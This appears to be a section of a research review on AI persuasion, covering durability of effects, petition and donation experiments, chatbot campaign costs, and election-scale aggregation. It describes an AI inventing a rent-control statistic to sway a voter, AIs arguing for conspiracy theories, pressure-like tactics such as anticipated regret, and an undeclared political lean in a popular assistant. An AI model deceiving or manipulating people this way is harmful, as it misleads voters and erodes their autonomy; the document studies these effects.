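Careful thought can preserve a false belief as easily as a true one. Suppose an AI tells a voter that rents doubled in every city that ended rent control, and the figure is invented. She works out what that would mean for her own rent, discusses it with her sister, and still supports rent control ten months later because nobody has told her that the figure was false.

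A fading belief is just as ambiguous. The voter may have forgotten the conversation, which would show only that the AI's influence was weak. Or she may have looked up the figure, found that it was wrong and changed her mind back, which would show that she could still correct that influence. The effect can also shrink without anyone changing back, for example if a local campaign brings the same arguments to everyone and the control group catches up. Researchers can check for this by reporting each group's average as well as the difference between the groups.

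The follow-ups in the table measured ratings, which can't show whether people forgot the AI's arguments or thought them over and rejected them. A follow-up could test this by reminding a random half of the persuaded group of the main arguments before asking for a rating. The reminder should restore much of the effect if people had merely forgotten the arguments, but little of it if they had rejected them.

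Another test would compare how long people stay persuaded of true and false claims. If people gradually check what they have heard, a shift towards a false claim should fade faster than an equal shift towards a true one. In the experiments where an AI argued for conspiracy theories, researchers corrected the false claims in the same session, because leaving people misled for a month would have been hard to justify. As a result, nobody knows how long those beliefs would have lasted without correction.

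### Petitions and donations

People can act on a new opinion before it fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional canvasser, or with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers knew this cause well, since their firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

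Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average share of the bonus that people donated by 6.6 percentage points and the AI raised it by 21.3, a difference of 14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1). Each point is worth a penny per person, so the AI raised about 15 pence more per person than the canvassers did. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

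About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation, and the difference between them was 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0). People may have forgotten the arguments, or some may have felt they had already done their share. The charity still had the money from the first donation, so an effect can have lasting consequences even after the opinion behind it has gone.

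*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger pair of experiments that measured both attitudes and actions. The researchers assigned 14,779 British adults to conversations about eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or to a neutral chat. To count as having signed, a participant had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization, and press the button.

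| Outcome | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Chose to give to the petition's sponsor instead of another charity | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of a bonus donated to the sponsor | +4.9 pp | Not measured |

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither differs significantly from zero, but there are few points to compare. A rough calculation gives intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first study and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so the correlations alone can't rule out a moderate relationship.

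The results for individual strategies are better evidence that attitudes and actions differ. In the first study, instructions to give information about the issue increased support for the petition more than other instructions did (0.20 standard deviations against 0.07), but did not increase signing more (12 percentage points against 13). In the second study, the same strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign. It increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act, 20.6 for moving them from small commitments to larger ones, and 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies.

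The earlier experiments' finding that facts account for most of AI's persuasive effect was the main reason to think that AI persuades people rationally, but that finding may hold only for opinions. Some of the strategies that worked better for signatures, such as making people anticipate regret or building up their commitments, are closer to pressure than to argument. Still, the information strategy's effect was about four-fifths of the average. Because the control group talked about something else, some of the measured effect of the conversations may come just from spending seven minutes thinking about a petition.

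In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the effect on signing came mostly from people who did. Someone who has always opposed nuclear weapons has little room to become more opposed, but may never have got around to signing a petition. A person who moves only from strong to mild disagreement still won't sign. Similarly, in the US election experiment, opponents changed their preferences and supporters became more willing to vote.

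Getting a supporter to sign seems easier to reconcile with autonomy than changing an opponent's mind, because signing fits a view the person already held. It can still conflict with autonomy if the person signs only to end an uncomfortable conversation. Asking signers a week later whether they were glad they had signed would help to distinguish those who wanted to sign from those who felt pressured.

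### Whether people would talk without being paid

Participants in the British policy experiments could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they averaged seven turns. Many people seem willing to continue a conversation once it has started. Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and found that getting people to start a conversation is harder.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
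|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

The advertisement that offered no payment cost about $200 and led to 55 conversations, counting anyone who sent at least one message. Of the 8,253 people who saw the version offering a dollar, 73 (0.9%) sent two or more messages. If the same share of 130 million American adults responded, there would be about 1.1 million conversations. If each had a 5% chance of changing a voter's mind, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes. Prolific is cheaper but has only about 110,000 active American users, enough for about 5,500 votes at the same 5% chance.

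Chen, Kalla and colleagues put the cost of persuading a voter with video advertisements at $100, which makes the chatbot look like a bargain. This comparison depends heavily on one assumption. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in real life, where people barely watch, and used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer was 14%. At $50 per thousand views, the two assumptions give:

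$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

They also assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect outside the survey. But the transcripts showed that people who came from Meta engaged less than paid participants, which suggests the effect would be smaller. If the calculation used the experts' median, advertising would be far cheaper than the chatbot. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that few people accept such an invitation, but very weak evidence about which method costs less.

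### A small shift across millions of people

Unlike a campaign, the developer of a popular assistant doesn't have to find an audience. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans*, hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Even a small effect could therefore matter if it pushes people in the same direction.

Suppose 10 million voters each discuss an election with an AI, and 1% of them switch from one of two candidates to the other. Those 100,000 switches change the margin by 200,000 votes, because each one takes a vote from one candidate and adds it to the other's total.

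| Direction of the switches | Extra people switching to the favored candidate | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| All towards the same candidate | 100,000 | 200,000 votes |
| 55% towards one, 45% towards the other | 10,000 | 20,000 votes |
| Each equally likely to go either way | Typically about √100,000 ≈ 316 | About 630 votes |

The same number of people change their vote in every row. When the directions are random, the switches almost cancel out, and an experiment that reported only the average would find no effect. A slight common lean, as in the second row, changes the margin about thirty times as much. An undeclared lean in a widely used model therefore matters more for an election than the same amount of influence from thousands of advisers who disagree with each other.

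A voter who changes their vote because of an invented statistic has been misled just as badly even if another voter was misled in the opposite direction.

The effect on an election also depends on when people talk with the AI. A shift that loses 60% in a month hardly weakens by election day if the conversation takes place two days before. Repeated conversations could also maintain the shift. If each monthly conversation moves someone by 3 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one, the total just after each conversation approaches 3 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 5 points. This assumes that every conversation is equally persuasive, but people might tire of the same case or come to trust the AI more the longer they use it.
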